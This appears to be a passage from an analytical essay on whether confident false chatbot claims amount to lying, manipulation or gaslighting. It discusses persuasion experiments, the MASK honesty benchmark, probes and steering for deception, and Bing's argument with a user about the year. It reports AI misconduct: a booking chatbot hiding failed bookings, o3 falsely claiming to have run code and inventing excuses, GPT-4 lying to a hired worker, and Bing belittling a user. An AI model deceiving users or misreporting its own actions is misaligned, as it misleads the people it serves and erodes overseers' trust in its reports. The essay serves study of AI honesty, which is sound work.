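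One of their methods closely resembles preference training. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. In another method, they trained models to imitate persuasive conversations. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
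|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (open-weight models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Model imitates persuasive conversations (open-weight models) | +0.3, may be chance | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt tells Llama 3.1 405B to make up information | −0.7, may be chance | −2.5 |

The GPT-4o comparison has the largest drop in accuracy but is the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI has not disclosed how its training of the two versions differed. The drop may have nothing to do with human feedback.

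The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The most effective prompt was an instruction to use facts and evidence. With this prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of this approach. Telling Llama to invent information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Developers may therefore be able to avoid the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy if they can make models produce many claims without making more of them false.

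A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to research the issues beforehand. The AI systems still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

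The AI's advantage over the debaters came from how much it said. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied.

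Confident wording did not explain why the AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders. It used fewer intensifying words than they did, but also fewer hedges, and its lead remained after adjusting for both. This is a good reason to treat sounding sure and being convincing as separate effects, and training could increase one without the other.

The AI's effect on opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. Both projects tested political opinions, on which people can reasonably disagree, so neither measured how easily a chatbot could talk someone out of a fact such as the current year.

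### Whether models aim to convince

In both persuasion projects, the researchers told the models to persuade. The results show how well models can persuade when told to, but not whether training makes them try to persuade people without being told.

Williams and colleagues' experiments come closer, because no prompt asked for manipulation. Their booking chatbot avoided bad feedback in several ways, and their therapy chatbot treated users differently depending on how they would respond. A person trying to influence others would also adapt like this.

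However, the training rewarded each of these replies in the situations where the model later gave them. The model may have learned to encourage users who were described in certain ways, and to report success after a failed booking, without representing what the user would come to believe. When the researchers let the models reason in a hidden scratchpad, some passages looked like strategy, but more often the reasoning justified the rewarded reply. It is hard to tell from such text whether the model had a plan or was producing an excuse.

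Wen and colleagues found a little evidence against deliberate deceit. They tested a detector, based on a model's internal activity, that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs. It did little better than guessing on their own models' misleading programs. So the misleading programs probably don't come from the same internal state as deliberately trained sabotage, but a detector can fail for many other reasons.

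A better test would vary what the listener already believes while keeping the reward the same, which none of these studies did. If a model aims to convince, it should argue less with someone who already agrees and change its approach when an argument fails. If it has only learned a style that raters like, it should argue in much the same way with everyone.

### What this explains about Bing

Willison suspected that Microsoft had released Bing's model without training it on human feedback. If so, preference training can't have caused the model's behaviour, and even if Microsoft did use such training, it would explain only part of that behaviour.

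Bing's confident wording doesn't need such an explanation. A model that has only learned to continue text can state an old release date flatly, because film news is usually written that way. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training, but the test used exam questions, whose answers don't go out of date the way a film's release status does. OpenAI says most of GPT-4's pre-training data ends in September 2021, which fits the cutoff in Bing's leaked instructions.

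Bing was also unconvincing. It contradicted itself about the dates and refused to hear arguments for its own position. These contradictions are more like the arguments Wen and colleagues' reading model gave before preference training than those it gave afterwards. Few raters would have preferred Bing's insults, either. Too little preference training, or none, explains this part of the conversation better than preference training does.

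Preference training is a more plausible influence on ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human feedback, and a rater who had not seen the news could easily have approved of such a calm, orderly answer. Nobody has tested this by comparing a model before and after preference training in a dispute about a recent event. Leng and colleagues used existing models from both stages, so other researchers could run the comparison without training new ones.

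## Whether a confident false claim is a lie

Most definitions of lying depend on what the speaker believed and intended, so a claim can be false, confident and badly supported without being a lie. Belief and intent are hard to establish for a chatbot. Liang and colleagues found that training for approval can make a model's claims differ from its own estimates of what is true, which resembles lying but doesn't show that the model intended to deceive.

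### What a lie requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying, under which a speaker lies if they tell another person something they believe to be false and intend that person to believe it.

A lie need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied, although his statement was true. And someone who sincerely says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction is not lying, even if the enemy has none. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it, so Bing could have been lying although it didn't convince its user.

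Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver does not believe. Unlike lying, it has to succeed, and it doesn't require a false statement. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Mary hasn't lied, but if John concludes that she hasn't seen him, she has deceived John.

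Philosophers disagree about these conditions. According to the abstract of *Lying and Deception*, several have recently argued that a lie needs no intent to deceive. Another definition in the encyclopedia counts any behaviour as lying if its function is to give others false information or to withhold true information. A machine without a mind could meet that definition, but only if it was designed or trained to misinform people. Bing's chatbot got the year wrong, but it is not known to have been trained to do so.

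*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) summarises definitions made for AI systems, which refer only to behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it acts as it does to bring that outcome about, so that it would be willing to act differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

The paper illustrates this with a game. A defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and only the defender knows which. It always stands its ground, because the attacker attacks only those who retreat. If the attacker were certain not to attack, a weak defender would retreat and reveal its weakness. A weak defender therefore bluffs to prevent an attack.

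Researchers could run the same test on a chatbot by removing whatever a false claim might achieve and seeing whether the chatbot still makes it. If a chatbot says the year is 2022 even to users who already believe that, it can't be saying so to win an argument.

### The argument that errors are not lies

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. A speaker lies only if it believes its statement to be false and intends someone to accept it.
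2. Language models have no beliefs.
3. Language models have no intentions.
4. So a language model's false statements are not lies.

If lying requires both a belief that the claim is false and an intention to deceive, a chatbot that lacks either one cannot lie. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that it makes little sense to credit a model with literal beliefs or intentions, because it can continue a text in the voice of countless characters and has no voice of its own.

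Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, reject the second premise, at least for practical purposes. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France can repeat this when asked and also use it, for example when someone in the south of France wants directions to the capital. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. Larger models pass such consistency checks more often. This definition makes belief measurable but doesn't establish that models believe things as people do, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this is still debated.

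A model that states an outdated fact is wrong but isn't lying, whether or not it has beliefs. If it learned from text written before a film's release, it will say that the film isn't out yet, and will presumably say the same when asked neutrally. Its statement therefore doesn't contradict any beliefs it may have. Whether models have beliefs affects whether a false claim is a lie only when a model's own outputs conflict.

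The third premise is harder to assess. Under the behavioural definition, a machine can have intentions, but the accompanying definition of an agent requires that the system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A chatbot's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so most of that adaptation would have to happen in training. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback might qualify, since it learned to hide failures because doing so brought better feedback. There is no sign that Bing's chatbot learned to mislead people about the year in a similar way.

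### Made up, out of date or in character

Shanahan and colleagues want to keep the ordinary distinctions between saying something false in good faith, saying it to deceive, and saying it from a habit of making things up. They think only the last applies literally to a language model, but a model can play a character who does either of the others.

Their example of a false claim made in good faith closely resembles the error about the film. Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. A model trained before then, with no web access or current date, names France, the 2018 winner, as the champion. It is playing a knowledgeable, truthful person from 2018.

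They also propose telling invented, outdated and deceptive answers apart by giving the model the same prompt many times. Invented answers will vary in meaning, while an outdated answer will stay much the same. A deceptive character's answer may also stay the same, but it should change with the listener. Suppose a model plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can catch the deception.

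DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which fits the first pattern. The test is easy to run and doesn't require access to a model's weights. But a stable answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can become consistent without better information about the date. OLMo 2 1B settled on a single year even when its example answers contained no years.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and say it is unclear how well their account applies after fine-tuning, which nearly all public chatbots have undergone. The claim that no character is the model's own may be weaker when a developer has spent months training one assistant character into the model.

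### Indifference to the truth

Liang and colleagues took the name of their Bullshit Index from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, as long as he seems sincere. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to avoid saying it.

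Hicks and colleagues (2024) argued that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT better than "lying" or "hallucinating" does. Their short version for general readers, Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, says that chatbots cannot care whether what they say is true. Fisher explains that Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which includes an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which lacks that intention and requires only indifference to the truth. A machine without attitudes seems to have this indifference automatically.

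Fisher doubts that it is so simple, because indifference may itself be a state of mind, which a mindless machine can't have. On the usual view, saying something also requires intentions. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. If models are equally mindless, they may not be speakers at all, and then they can neither lie nor bullshit. The traditional definition of lying has the same problem, because the encyclopedia's standard account of making a statement already involves a belief and an intention.

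She therefore defines bullshit without referring to mental states. A model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a claim without first assessing whether the claim is true. Under this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to, because developers can add checks.

Fisher thought ChatGPT seemed to have started checking its outputs. Her evidence was how it responded to a question about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. In October 2023 it gave a detailed story that included photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it responded to the same prompt that no such incident was documented and that she might be "confusing or misremembering events".

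Perhaps it had, but we can't tell from the reply alone. A model could have learned to answer odd-sounding questions that way without checking anything. ChatGPT also blamed confusion when it wrongly denied that Maduro had been captured. The same kind of refusal that keeps a model from inventing a story about a pond can lead it to deny a true story that is unfamiliar to it.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, thinks that Fisher and other critics have not fully answered Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. He argues that Hicks and colleagues' view has implausible implications and that calling the output bullshit undermines efforts to reduce harm in education.

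The broad version of the charge, that every output is bullshit because of how models work, also can't explain why Bing's answer changed, since the label applies equally to the correct date and the false one. Fisher's version is more useful because it would apply only to a chatbot that doesn't check its answer against search results. The Bullshit Index likewise treats indifference as a matter of degree.

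### Three hard cases

Bing gave the year as 2023, then as 2022 after the user pointed out that 2023 contradicted its claim about the film. The second answer is better described as bullshit than as a lie, because the chatbot stated whatever year its side of the argument needed. Its earlier correct answer makes the 2022 claim look like a lie, but it had also placed December 2022 in the future, both before and after giving the correct date. By Ren and colleagues' standard, answers that conflict like this count as no belief, so the later statement had no belief to contradict.

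**Gemini 3** is the opposite case, because its answers about 2026 were true but its traces described the news as fiction or a test. If the traces recorded its beliefs, Gemini was stating truths it took to be false, like Sartre's prisoner. But the prisoner wanted his interrogators to believe him. Someone who thinks they are taking part in a fiction has no such aim, which is why the traditional definition doesn't count actors or novelists as liars. So Gemini's answers were probably not lies, even if we grant that it has beliefs and intentions. Users had no reason to object to the answers, but the traces would worry anyone who wanted the model's answers to reflect what it took to be true.

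The behaviour of OpenAI's o3 comes closest to what people usually mean by a lie. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that the model had claimed to run code it could not run, and had invented excuses when questioned. An old training cutoff can't explain the false claim, since it concerned the model's own actions minutes earlier.

The original claim may still have an innocent explanation. OpenAI (2025) describes o3 as a model that learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning and can run Python code while it reasons. If o3 often had Python during training, "I ran the code" would often have been true then. The same sentence is false in a setting without the tool, much as "the film isn't out yet" becomes false after the release.

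The excuses are harder to defend. o3 may have filled in whatever would make its earlier claim true, as GPT-4 did when it produced false factors to support its answers about prime numbers. If its reasoning trace was no longer in the context, o3 had no record of what it had done. By Shanahan and colleagues' test, it was probably making up the excuses on the spot if it gave a different one each time someone regenerated the reply. It would look much more like deceit if o3 kept to one story with users who couldn't check it and dropped that story with users who could.

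### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

Ren and colleagues built MASK, their benchmark, to separate lies from errors on a large scale. It contains 1,500 examples written by people, each built around a statement such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". (It was 11.4%.) The procedure has three stages:

1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement for someone the facts would embarrass.
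2. In neutral prompts, the model answers the same question three times. For yes-or-no questions it also answers two related ones. If the answers conflict, the model has no belief.
3. Another model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them.

A lie is a difference between the answer under pressure and the belief, whatever the truth is:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Belief accurate? | Counts as a lie? |
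|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes, although it is true |

The third row describes the case of the outdated film, and the fourth describes Sartre's prisoner. An ordinary test of accuracy would fail the statement in the third row and pass the one in the fourth.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and listed lie rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model in their main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27% of cases. Neither counts as a lie under MASK.

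Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Across 27 models, computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. The scoring may partly explain the negative correlation, since a small model that contradicts itself when asked neutrally has no consistent belief and so can't be scored as lying.

The method's main weakness is that MASK doesn't check for intent. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which someone could plausibly use the output to deceive, and they treat the intent as built in. But a model's statement can also differ from its belief by accident. GPT-4's invented factors, which it rejected in a new session, would meet the condition in the table, even though nobody had given it a reason to mislead anyone about them.

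Role-play causes a similar difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model may treat such a prompt as an instruction to play a deceptive character, like an actor whose audience knows that the lines are fiction. When the researchers asked models how plausible the MASK settings were, larger and newer models generally rated most of them unconvincing. The published lie rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025. If newer models recognize the settings as artificial, their results on the same prompts may reveal little about how they treat real users.

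To check that they were measuring lies, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it had lied after it had answered under pressure, using a question meant to take it out of its role. Its reports agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the labels as a record of mismatched answers. It is weaker evidence of intent, because an actor would also admit after the play that the lines were untrue.

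One of MASK's six types of prompt comes close to testing insistence. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes this type, "Doubling Down", as testing whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already produced. However, the model had a reason to tell the original falsehood. MASK also deliberately leaves out disputes like the one about Maduro. Its designers avoided prompts that claim new evidence and tried to stay within the years covered by training data, since a model might otherwise reasonably conclude that the world had changed.

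### Probes of a model's internal numbers

A probe is meant to detect lying without relying on what the model writes. Researchers record the numbers inside a model while it produces honest and dishonest statements, train a simple formula to tell the two sets apart, and then apply it to new statements.

The difference between the two sets can also be used to change a model's behaviour. Ren and colleagues ran the same inputs with an instruction to be honest ($x^+$) and with one to be dishonest ($x^-$), and subtracted the resulting numbers at each of several layers:

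$$v = \text{Act}(x^+) - \text{Act}(x^-)$$

They then trained small additions to the model that moved its internal numbers in the direction $v$. This raised the honesty score by 6.6 percentage points in Llama 2 7B and by 13.1 in the 13B version. Adding an instruction to the prompt to be honest and truthful raised the scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points respectively, so the instruction worked better than the internal change for the smaller model.

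A direction found this way may represent playing a role rather than lying, because it separates text written under two instructions, one of which is to act dishonestly. Researchers would need examples that are certainly lies to check this, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that the usual way of producing them leaves it unclear whether the model is deceiving or acting.

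Probes can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of falsehood, which may be why Wen and colleagues' detector did poorly on programs that misled people after preference training.

Anthropic tested several honesty and lie-detection techniques on models that generate statements they believe to be false. The best techniques involved prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples against deception. Anthropic describes the ideal model as truthful to the best of its knowledge. Such a model could still tell a user that a film released two months ago had not come out, if it believed this.

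### Reasoning that states an aim to mislead

A mismatch between what a model says and what it later does is weak evidence of a lie if nobody knows what the model was doing when it made the statement. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which AI agents announced their next move, and counts an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else. By this measure, 44% of announcements were lies when the agents had no permission to lie, and 65% were when they did.

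In most of the lies, an agent announced an attack and then didn't attack, or attacked a different target. An agent that changed its mind would have behaved the same way, so 44% probably overstates the rate of lying. Permission to lie doubled the share of announcements that named the wrong target, from 17% to 34%. This is stronger evidence of lying, because a change of mind shouldn't depend on whether the rules allow lying.

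A reasoning trace can help show whether a false claim is a lie, because it may include the plan to deceive. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and falsely told a hired worker that it had impaired vision. OpenAI reported that when the model reasoned aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Ren and colleagues cite later studies in which AI agents deceived people to achieve a goal.

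That reasoning has most of what the errors about dates lack. It includes the truth, a statement that contradicts it, a listener who is meant to believe the statement, and a purpose for the false belief. Under the behavioural definition, one could also predict that GPT-4 would have dropped the excuse if the worker had been willing to help a robot.

Traces have their own weaknesses. Companies may hide them or show only summaries. A model may state a plan as part of a role that the evaluators' scenario invited. A trace can also justify a reply without having caused it, as often seemed to happen in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The absence of a stated plan is even weaker evidence, since a model can mislead someone without writing down that it will.

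Still, unlike GPT-4's reasoning, the published excerpts of Gemini's reasoning in disputes about the date contain no stated aim of misleading the user. Nobody has published a reasoning trace for Bing's conversation about the film, so only the text that the user saw is available.

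## Whether it is manipulation or gaslighting, and what it does to users

Bing's claim that the year was 2022 was probably not a lie, but a speaker can manipulate people without lying. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which treats deception as one kind of manipulation, gives the example of someone who tries to keep a friend from boarding a plane by telling them about real, recent plane crashes.

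### Four dimensions of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues sort the conditions that others have proposed for manipulation into four groups (incentive, intent, covertness and harm). They find problems with each and don't settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would have increased its reward in training. For example, a recommender trained to maximise viewing time has an incentive to draw people into a long series that they finish only because they have already watched so much. But the system may never learn to act on this incentive, and a system without such an incentive could still manipulate someone by chance.

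Requiring intent excludes accidental cases. Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Some accounts of human manipulation require only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence people know about and accept is persuasion, while influence they know about and don't accept is coercion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects to tying manipulation so closely to covertness, and gives the classic counterexample of guilt trips, which can work even when the target recognises them.

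One proposed test for harm is whether the person would have been better off without the action. The answer often depends on values. For example, making people organ donors by default greatly increases registrations by exploiting inertia, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that harms anyone.

The conversation about the film is a weak case on all four dimensions. Nobody has shown that Bing's training rewarded it for winning arguments. It may have learned to quarrel from its training text, since novels and web pages contain plenty of manipulative dialogue. There is no evidence of a plan. Bing tried quite openly to change the user's mind, and the harm was probably limited to wasted time.

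Some of Bing's replies were still manipulative in style. Telling the user they had lost its "trust and respect" was a guilt trip. Bing also ended most of its replies with a smiling emoji, which Carroll and colleagues mention as a way for chatbots to play on people's emotions. Willison found the smileys increasingly "chilling". The closing ultimatum resembled coercion but wasn't, because coercion leaves the target with only one acceptable option and this user could close the window.

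The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback is a much stronger case, with only its intent in doubt. Its reward gave it an incentive to hide failed bookings, users couldn't see the error message, and anyone who believed it would have ended up without a ticket.

### From a play to a philosophical term

The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light* and its film versions, although the word appears in none of them. *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (Spear, 2019) retells the plot of the 1944 film. Gregory marries Paula to get at jewels hidden in her house. When he secretly searches the attic, the lamps he lights there make the gaslight dim in the other rooms. Paula notices, and Gregory assures her that she is imagining it. He wants her to believe that she is mad, so he also makes it look as if she has been stealing and hiding things,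 then blames her memory.

According to the London Review of Books, psychoanalysts were writing about "the gaslight phenomenon" by the late 1960s. In 1981 two of them, Victor Calef and Edward Weinshel, described a victimiser who tries to make the victim feel crazy and a victim who "more or less complies".

In a 2014 analysis, part of which Philosophy News reprinted, the philosopher Kate Abramson describes gaslighting as emotional manipulation in which someone tries, "consciously or not", to make another person feel that her perceptions, memories or beliefs have no basis at all. Gaslighting differs from dismissing someone because it aims to stop her from taking herself seriously. Abramson thinks gaslighters do this through demands backed by threats, which may be only implied. Her main example is the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*, in which a golfer's fiancé wants her to give up her career, belittles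 her ability to run her own life and hints that he might leave.

Spear agrees with Abramson about the aim but thinks she neglects evidence and trust. Gregory persuades Paula with fabricated evidence, which works because she considers him a reliable judge. When he disputes whether her mind can be trusted, she can't keep her confidence in both him and herself. If she seriously doubted his credibility, he might still control what she did, but he couldn't change her opinion of herself.

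Stark (2019), in *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, identifies two gaslighting tactics. A gaslighter "sidesteps" the evidence against his view and "displaces" the dispute by blaming the other person's judgement on some defect in her. In Stark's example, Robin complains that her friend Norm is always late, and Norm replies, "You really have a problem with time, don't you?" Stark counts these tactics as gaslighting only if the target's judgement is justifiable and the gaslighter's is not.

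The sociologist Paige Sweet puts more emphasis on social power. She interviewed 43 women from domestic violence support groups and, according to the sociology magazine Contexts, concluded that gaslighting depends on inequalities of gender, sexuality and race, and that people with less structural power don't have the means to gaslight a partner. Abramson's 2024 book also says that gaslighters can use sexist and racist norms as leverage, according to Kirkus Reviews, but this is a weaker claim because leverage can come from other sources too.

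Kirk-Giannini's more recent account, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, focuses on the choice the victim faces. The wife in the play can believe her husband and conclude that something is seriously wrong with her, or disbelieve him and probably lose her marriage.

| Account | Aim | Source of power | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramson | To leave the target no standing to disagree, perhaps unconsciously | Threats that matter to the target, such as the loss of a relationship | Self-distrust is what the gaslighter seeks |
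| Spear | The same | The target's trust in the gaslighter's judgement | The attempt fails unless the target comes to distrust herself |
| Stark | To make the target suppress or doubt a justifiable judgement, perhaps unconsciously | The target cares what the gaslighter thinks | Self-doubt is what the gaslighter seeks |
| Sweet | To make the target question her sanity | Social inequality | The target questions her sanity |
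| Kirk-Giannini | None required | The cost of distrusting the speaker | The target must distrust either herself or the speaker |

### How well Bing fits

Bing clearly used both of Stark's tactics. It sidestepped the evidence when it offered proof but never gave it, and when it refused to let the user explain. It displaced the dispute when it called the user confused, unreasonable and stubborn. The user was right about the year, and Bing had no justification for its claim because it had given the correct date itself. But Stark counts these tactics as gaslighting only if they are part of an attempt to manipulate someone. Manipulators always have an aim, even if they aren't aware of it, and nobody has shown that Bing had one.

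In one of Stark's examples, Norm denies being late because a bug in his calendar app has recorded his meetings at the wrong time. He is wrong, but he isn't gaslighting Robin, because he has evidence for what he says. A chatbot with an old knowledge cutoff is in much the same position. When Gemini 3 first told Karpathy that the year wasn't 2025, its search tool was off and its training text supported an earlier year. This excuse became weaker with every article Karpathy supplied, and it hardly applies to Bing, because the right date was already in the conversation.

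Abramson's description of how gaslighters respond to a challenge fits Bing surprisingly well. As Spear summarises it, they don't engage with the evidence, but broaden their attack to the other person's capacities and motives, and finally resort to manipulation. Bing disputed the date, blamed the user's phone, attacked the user's character, and ended with an ultimatum. Such behaviour might reveal an inability to tolerate disagreement in a person, but a language model could just be producing the likely continuation of a quarrel.

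Bing lacked the power that most of these accounts require. It claimed authority ("I'm Bing, and I know the date"), but the user had no relationship with it to lose and could check the year on a phone. In Kirk-Giannini's terms, the user would lose almost nothing by distrusting Bing. The highlights don't show the user ever seriously considering that Bing might be right, so on Spear's account any gaslighting failed.

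### Whether to use the word

Willison put the exchange under the heading "It started gaslighting people", and there is a reasonable case for using that term. Users can see the pattern in a chatbot's replies but can't inspect its motives. Kirk-Giannini notes that accounts of gaslighting that don't require intent may be easier to apply, because we don't have to establish what a speaker wanted. This is a considerable advantage here, because people disagree about whether chatbots can want anything.

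A chatbot could also make people doubt themselves without anyone intending it. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) gives the example of a human-resources chatbot that tells an employee their holiday has been approved and later denies having said so. Unless the employee has kept a copy, they may start to doubt that the conversation took place. The framework calls this gaslighting and lists it under manipulation that may be unintentional. The term fits this hypothetical case much better than that of Bing's user, because the employee can't settle the matter by looking at a phone.

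The main argument against the word "gaslighting" is that, without a condition on intent, it can cover almost any disagreement. Kirk-Giannini concedes this difficulty, since whenever someone contradicts us, we have to either revise our belief or conclude that they are wrong.

Writers on AI use "gaslighting" for very different things. Landymore uses it for a chatbot that kept miscounting letters but never questioned the user's competence. In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think* (2025), Zhu, Chen and colleagues use it for users falsely telling models that correct answers are wrong, which lowered the accuracy of three models by 25–29% on average. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of users' complaints, lists "sycophantic or gaslighting tendencies" as a cause of excessive validation, although validating people is nearly the opposite of making them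 distrust themselves.

Some mental health experts worry that such broad use of "gaslighting" makes it harder to name the abuse the word originally described. The publisher's description of Abramson's *On Gaslighting* (2024) refers to someone who isn't just lying but "trying to drive you crazy". Screenshots alone are weak evidence for such a serious accusation against a program.

The case against calling it "gaslighting" seems stronger, at least for Bing. It is more precise to say that the chatbot attacked the user's reliability instead of checking the date, and anyone can verify this from the screenshots. "Gaslighting" also suggests that the chatbot had a purpose and that the user came to doubt themselves, and the conversation shows neither. Developers can still treat the tactics as a serious fault, because a user who is tired, isolated or less sure of the facts might respond differently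 to the same replies.

### Purpose and effect in European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

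An effect on behaviour can therefore be enough even if nobody wanted it. But the word "purposefully" still suggests that someone, or something, must have used the technique deliberately. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before lawmakers agreed the final text, interpreted the word using the same definition of intent as Carroll and colleagues. That interpretation would exclude systems that manipulate people only incidentally.

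*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests other ways to establish a purpose. A court could attribute to the system the intentions of its designers, its users or the service it belongs to, or ask whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence cases. According to the paper, this becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designers. Under a foreseeability test, a company that kept offering a chatbot after learning that it led users into harmful delusions would presumably have a weaker defence than one that had no warning.

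The argument with Bing took place before the Act existed, and it would almost certainly fall outside Article 5 because a dispute about the year didn't distort any important decision. A chatbot that convinced someone that the correct voter registration deadline was wrong would have a clearer effect on behaviour. But a simple error isn't a manipulative or deceptive technique, so someone would still have to show that the chatbot had used one.

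### What users believe

Bing's user was not convinced, so the conversation can't show how confident false claims affect people who believe them. Experiments provide better evidence, although most of them don't involve a chatbot that insists on its claims.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Developers could easily make this worse by training models to give the longer replies that many users like.

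The researchers also reworded the explanations to sound less certain when the model's internal confidence was low. This brought readers' estimates closer to the truth. But like any warning based on a model's own confidence, this rewording would probably fail to flag outdated facts.

How a model words its doubts also affects how much users rely on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system hedged in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes seems unlikely to work better than either kind of hedge, because it isn't about the particular answer the user is reading.

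Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested active persuasion in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People took a quiz while talking to either a language model or a person paid for successful persuasion. Some persuaders argued for the right answer and others for a wrong one. The model persuaded people more often than the humans did in both cases, and people did worse on the quiz when it argued for wrong answers.

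This experiment comes closer to the Bing conversation than experiments on political opinions do, because the questions had correct answers. But the researchers had told the model which answer to promote, so the results don't show what happens when a chatbot defends its own mistake. People also had more reason to defer to the model on a quiz question than on what year it is.

No experiment from 2026 appears to have measured how often people abandon a correct belief because a chatbot keeps contradicting them. Researchers could test this by recording people's answers and confidence, then having a chatbot politely repeat a false claim to one group and blame another group for being confused. Afterwards, they would need to ask separately about the fact and about people's trust in their own memory, because someone can accept a false date without concluding that their memory is failing. Most accounts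 of gaslighting concern losing trust in one's memory.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) provides some qualitative evidence of self-doubt among people using chatbots with manipulative designs. A few participants did not challenge a chatbot's strange behaviour because they distrusted their own judgement or trusted the system too much. Some, especially those who knew little about AI, tended to believe the chatbot's answers and second-guess themselves. One participant said that a chatbot's personal question had "crossed a line" but did not call it manipulative.

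These findings suggest that Spear's condition of trust matters for chatbots too. But people's comments can't show how often self-doubt occurs, and the participants were reacting to several kinds of design, in which false claims about the world were only one possible element.

### Chatbots that affirm false beliefs

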